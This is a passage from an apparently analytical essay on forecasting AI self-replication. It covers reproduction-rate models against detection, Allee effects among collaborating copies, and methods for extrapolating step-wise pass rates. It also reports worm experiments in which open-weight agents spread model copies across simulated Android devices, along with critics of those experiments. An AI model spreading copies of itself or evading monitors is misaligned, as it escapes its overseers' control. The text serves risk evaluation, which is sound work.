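| 20% | 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0% |

At a 19% success rate, growth becomes impossible once d passes about 15%, so defenders can prevent it without catching most attempts. If copies could keep trying until they were stopped, the formula would reduce to R = p/d, and the population could grow only if an attempt were more likely to produce a new copy than to get an existing one stopped.

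If only failures attract attention, stronger agents gain twice, since they make more copies per attempt and expose themselves less often. With no limit on attempts and a probability f of being stopped after each failure,

R = p / (f(1 − p))

When f is 10%, an agent with a 6% success rate makes 0.6 copies, one with 19% makes 2.3, and one with 81% makes 43. A level of monitoring that contains today's weaker open models could therefore fail badly against a more reliable model.

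Both formulas assume that defenders stop only the copy they detect. But because all the copies behave alike, detecting one might lead defenders to the rest, so each additional copy would add to the risk for all of them. The worm experiment averaged about 43 failed attempts per run. If each failed attempt had a 1% chance of raising an alarm that ended the outbreak, about 35% of runs would end early. At 5%, about 89% would.

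Nobody measured these detection probabilities. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of concealment, and acknowledge that it left consistent traces that monitoring could look for. They think its slow pace gives defenders more time than a conventional worm would, but expect that advantage to shrink as models run faster. They also warn that an attacker could use the worm's reasoning ability to evade detection.

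### Copies that work together

The calculations so far treat copies as working alone. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) compares that case with one in which copies collaborate. In its basic model, each success adds κ copies on average, and the population loses a fraction μ of its copies in the time one attempt takes. A population of independent agents grows if its success rate exceeds μ/κ. When κ = 1, this is the same condition as p > d.

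If copies pool their work, the success rate can rise with the size of the population. Crawley and Tanaka assume that it follows

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N / N₀)^(−β)

where p₀ is the success rate measured with N₀ copies, and β sets how much each increase in numbers helps. In their example, a laboratory tests 16 copies and finds a 10% success rate when growth requires 20%. With β at 0.035, each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4%, yet a population above roughly 463 copies would grow. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect: a small population shrinks while a large one of the same species expands.

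The threshold is very sensitive to β. Doubling β to 0.07 lowers the critical population from 463 to about 86. Crawley and Tanaka present the model as a framework for thinking about the problem, and they don't claim that current agents are near such a threshold.

Some of their assumptions favour growth. They assume that a successful joint attempt adds copies in proportion to the existing population, that targets remain plentiful, and that a large population loses members at the same rate as a small one. A large population could well be easier to notice, which would raise the threshold or remove it. The evidence that success rises with the number of agents comes from other kinds of work, such as reproducing software with up to 1,024 of them.

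Still, testing one agent or a few can't rule the effect out. Crawley and Tanaka propose gradually increasing the number of agents in a controlled environment and measuring how the success rate changes. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16.

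## Turning component trends into a forecast

The methods so far estimate what an existing agent can do. To forecast when a future agent will be able to replicate, an evaluator has to choose a measure, score past models on it, and extend the trend. She could use the average component score, the score on the slowest-improving necessary component, or the end-to-end success rate on a simplified version of the task. The choice can move the forecast by more than a year.

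### How the choice of trend changes the date

In an invented example, replication has four necessary and independent steps, and testers try an agent on each step twice, six months apart. At the second test the agent obtains the weights 67% of the time, installs the software 50% of the time, gets the copy to answer 50% of the time and rents a server 11% of the time. The odds of success on every step have doubled since the first test. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 50% is odds of 1 and 80% is odds of 4. The forecaster assumes that the odds will continue to double every six months, which keeps the projected rates below 100%. The testers also have a simplified version of the task, in which they give the agent a server.

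| What the forecaster extends | First test | Second test | Months from second test until it reaches 50% | Success on the whole task at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the four steps | 31% | 44% | 2 | 3% |
| End-to-end success with a server supplied | 6% | 17% | 10 | 14% |
| Slowest step (renting a server) | 6% | 11% | 18 | 37% |
| Product of all four steps | 0.3% | 2% | 22 | 50% |

All four dates come from the same scores and the same rate of progress. The last one is correct here, because the steps are independent. The mean gives a date 20 months too early, because the agent is already decent at three of the steps. The simplified task gives a date a year too early, because it leaves out the step that is holding the agent back. If the testers had supplied the weights instead, the simplified task would have given almost the right date.

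The slowest step gives the earliest date at which the whole task could reach 50%, provided its trend holds and the agent can't bypass it. Its trend is also the hardest to measure. With ten attempts per test, the testers would have about a 54% chance of seeing no successes if the true pass rate were 6%, and a 31% chance if it were 11%. They could record zero both times and conclude that nothing had changed. If the odds of passing this step were quadrupling every six months, the whole task would reach 50% after about 14 months instead of 22.

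A forecaster with enough data should therefore project each step separately, combine the projections, and check the result against complete runs of the simplified task. Extrapolating the mean is useful only while the other measures are still near zero, and even then it indicates only the general pace of progress.

### Why the whole can arrive suddenly

When an agent has to pass many steps, its end-to-end success rate stays low for a long time and then climbs quickly. If n steps each have pass rate p, raising every step's pass rate by one percentage point raises the end-to-end rate by about n × pⁿ⁻¹ points. The table shows this for eight steps.

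| Pass rate on each step | Success on all eight | Gain from one more point on every step |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6% | 0.7 points |
| 80% | 17% | 1.7 points |
| 90% | 43% | 3.8 points |
| 95% | 66% | 5.6 points |

This overstates the suddenness a little, since the last few percentage points on any step are usually the hardest to gain. If the odds of passing each step double every six months, starting from a pass rate of 67%, the end-to-end rate rises from 4% to 17%, 39% and 62% over a year and a half. That climb is fast but gradual, and testers who made complete runs throughout would notice it as it happened. If they made only 20 runs at the start, though, they would have a 45% chance of seeing no successes in that first round.

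The end-to-end rate changes more sharply when a single step is the bottleneck. Suppose an agent passes seven steps 97% of the time and the eighth 5% of the time, so it completes 4% of its runs. If a new model passes the eighth step 90% of the time, the end-to-end rate rises to 73%, while the mean score rises only from 86% to 96%. Most of the jump between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in the Palisade experiments came from improvement on a bottleneck like this, and the two models came out three months apart.

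Progress on other multi-step work has been about as quick. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's findings by running its original code, which has much in common with installing unfamiliar software on a new machine. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. If each task had eight equal steps and saturation meant 95%, the failure rate per step would have fallen from about 18% to 0.6%. At that pace, the odds of completing a step double roughly every three months, and the invented forecasts above would be too slow by half.

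### Anthropic's forecast for small models

The most specific published forecast of this kind is Zhou and Freeman's October 2026 study. They think small open-weight models may be able to replicate across cheap household devices soon after the end of 2026, if the models keep improving at their historical rate. A population of such replicators could not be switched off from one central point. According to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the study divides replication into four steps: finding a target, gaining the ability to run programs on it, setting up a working model there, and spreading onwards. The study's experiments focus on the third step and on joining the steps together.

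One experiment tested whether a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, could install another model, Llama 3.1-8B, on nine kinds of unfamiliar machine, including a Mac, a computer with a gaming graphics card and a small single-board computer. It succeeded on eight. This result shows the range of hardware the model can handle, but not how often it would succeed on repeated attempts. In a related test, the model's first generation succeeded at setup only 45% of the time.

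Later generations did better because when an agent got stuck, the harness started a new one with the earlier agents' debugging notes and error logs. Success rose to between 61% and 84% over the following generations, with no change to the model's weights. Forecasts based on isolated attempts miss this gain, and raising the setup pass rate from 45% to 84% nearly doubles any product of pass rates that includes it. The researchers also let the small model consult Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, but this didn't help, reportedly because the small model couldn't come up with useful questions.

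Another experiment tested whether cheap hardware could run a useful model. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory and costing about $55. The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, an agent that had to write 100,000 tokens to make one copy would need about three days, which fits the researchers' estimate that the number of infected devices would double every few days. People did the installation, so the experiment shows only that the hardware can run the model.

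The complete sequence ran on a firewalled network of eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. The researchers planted a worm on one machine to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that completed the full cycle, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Smaller models could not join the steps together.

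Four complete sweeps in five trials are compatible with a true rate from 38% to 96%, by the Wilson method used earlier for the Palisade results. The success rate per machine is probably much higher. If the starting machine is included in both counts, the worm made 34 of a possible 35 new copies.

The experiment made two important simplifications. The devices had an open port that required no login, so the agent did not have to break in. For that reason, the authors call their result an upper bound on real-world success. The devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server and installed a weaker model, Llama 3.1-8B, on each machine. Opus 4.6 also spread a weaker model in the Palisade experiments.

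### How the date follows from the experiments

Zhou and Freeman took GLM-5.2's ability as the level that the full sequence requires, then used the past rate of improvement in small open-weight models to estimate when one would match it. They did not project the small models' own success rates on the sequence. Their rough estimate is the end of 2026, if the historical rate continues. The forecast therefore uses a trend in capability to estimate when small models will reach a threshold set by an end-to-end result.

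Whether a model matches GLM-5.2 depends on the skill being compared. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall capability, but similar to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cybersecurity. Task length also matters. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but in AISI's range tests it only matched the older Opus 4.5 on a long attack. A small model could likewise match GLM-5.2 on short tasks but fall behind when it has to complete a sequence of them. Zhou and Freeman describe today's small models this way, so this is the most likely reason their forecast would be too early.

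The forecast could also be too late. GLM-5.2 is the weakest model known to have completed this sequence, so the minimum capability needed lies between its level and that of the best model that failed. A small model might reach that minimum without matching GLM-5.2 in general. Inherited notes or a better harness could also lower the minimum.

A small model has already replicated end to end under a different simplification. In Palisade Research's May tests, Qwen3.6-27B, which is under Zhou and Freeman's limit of 30 billion parameters for a small model, copied itself in 33% of its runs. The targets in those tests had a datacenter GPU and a planted flaw, while the Android machines had no GPU and no password, so each test removed a difficulty that the other kept. End-to-end replication by small models was therefore still a forecast for the Android setup in the autumn, although it had happened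 in Palisade's setup in the spring. Neither result shows when a small model will be able to replicate on a real television box with its password set.

### What the critics dispute

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, which had explicit instructions to spread, and that the machines required no login. Nolan quotes him as saying the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo, a journalist at The Register, raised similar objections, according to The Dispute Index. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School viewed the post more favourably, as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

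Kurtzer is right about what the experiment demonstrated. A population of Llama copies that depends on GLM-5.2 running on a separate server has the central off switch that, according to the warning, a real replicator would lack. He is also right about hacking, though the paper had already conceded that point, which limits the result to devices that are already open. Many such devices exist. The Kimwolf botnet infected more than two million devices at its peak, most of them cheap TV boxes and routers.

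The objection about instructions is weaker. The study's claim is about whether an agent can spread, which is a separate question from whether it would do so unprompted. A person who wanted to release such a worm would also give it the same instructions.

The forecast depends less on what GLM-5.2 did in October than on how fast small models improve and how much harder real devices are than the simplified task. The critics say little about the rate of improvement. Their case is strongest on the difficulty of real devices, because Zhou and Freeman give a date only for matching a model on the simplified task and say that small replicators "may be possible soon after".

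### Misjudging a list of steps

Many forecasts rely partly on judgment because nobody has measured some of the steps. That judgment can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. People easily overrate a plan made of likely steps, because each step looks fine when considered alone. For example, a plan with eight steps that each have a 90% chance of success fails more often than it succeeds.

Listing every step and multiplying the probabilities is the obvious fix, but it can make the estimate too low, partly because people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If an agent would pass each of eight steps 98% of the time, it would complete the sequence 85% of the time. A cautious forecaster who caps each step at 90% would get 43%. If she then split every step in two and gave each half 90%, she would get 19%, although nothing about the agent had changed.

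A subtler mistake is failing to update along the way. Suppose a forecaster thinks that next year's agent is equally likely to be strong, passing each of eight steps 95% of the time, or weak, passing each 55% of the time. Her estimate for any single step is 75%, and multiplying eight of those gives 10%. But an agent that has passed six steps is almost certainly the strong one, so she should give the seventh step about 94%. Done properly, the calculation is

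0.5 × 0.95⁸ + 0.5 × 0.55⁸ ≈ 34%

The steps are independent for either agent. They are correlated in the forecast because the forecaster is uncertain which agent she will face, and this uncertainty grows the further ahead she looks.

Long lists also tend to leave out alternative routes. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source framework that calls a language model. Such an agent can spread by copying only the text files, so it never has to obtain or move weights, the step that stopped Opus 4 in most of its runs. It depends more on outside resources, and the copy is not complete in the sense used for the Palisade tests. But a forecaster whose list begins with "obtain the weights" would give this route a probability of zero.

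Lists of steps are still useful despite both errors. Forecasters should estimate the chance of success at each step given that the agent has reached it, account for other routes they can identify, and compare the result with complete runs of a similar task. Without that comparison, the product of the step probabilities can be far too low, as it was for Mythos Preview on AISI's 32-step range.

### A worked forecast

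The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator wants to estimate the chance that an agent released a year from now could set up a working copy of itself that is still running a week later. Today's best agent has these pass rates on five necessary steps, and she assumes that the odds of passing each one will double every six months.

| Step | Today | In a year |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | 83% | 95% |
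| Obtain a server | 37% | 70% |
| Install the software | 69% | 90% |
| Get the copy to answer | 50% | 80% |
| Keep it running for a day | 59% | 85% |
| **Product** | **6%** | **41%** |

The 41% estimate depends on the assumption that the steps are independent. Without that assumption, the projected pass rates are consistent with any end-to-end rate from 20% to 70%.

Nobody has tested whether the agent can avoid notice while it works or keep the copy running for the other six days. The evaluator's best guess is that it has a 50% chance of doing both, but she would not be surprised by anything from 20% to 90%. At 50%, the chance of success per attempt is about 20%.

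**Retries.** The agent may get several attempts, but some of their failures will have the same causes. The forecaster therefore treats them as equivalent to three independent attempts, though she thinks the right number could be anywhere from one to five. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 49%, which is her central forecast.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

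| Assumption | Range considered | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence between tested steps | 20% to 70% for the five steps together | 27% to 73% |
| Untested steps | 20% to 90% | 22% to 75% |
| Retries | 1 to 5 independent attempts | 20% to 68% |
| Dependence, untested steps and retries together | All at their lowest or all at their highest | 4% to 99% |

Each source of uncertainty alone gives the forecast a range of about 50 percentage points, and together they widen it to almost the full range from 0 to 100%. The extremes are unlikely, because all three assumptions would have to be wrong in the same direction. But the evaluator should not report 49% as though it came from the component scores, because it depends more on her guesses about detection and retries than on those scores.

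The pace of progress adds a similar amount of uncertainty. If the odds double only once during the year, the product is 20% instead of 41%, and the forecast falls to 27%. If they double three times, the product is 62% and the forecast is 67%.

Complete runs of today's agent would be the best way to estimate how much the steps depend on one another. The product of today's pass rates is 6%, so if the steps were independent, the agent would complete all five in about 6 of 100 runs. If it completed 15, its successes would be clustering in the same runs, or it would be finding routes the testers hadn't planned, and the evaluator should raise her projection above 41%. If it completed only one, errors would probably be carrying over from step to step, and she should lower it. The untested steps need their own tests, with someone watching the network and a copy left running for the full week. Retesting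 the five components more often would help her estimate the pace of progress, but it would not narrow any of the ranges in the last table.
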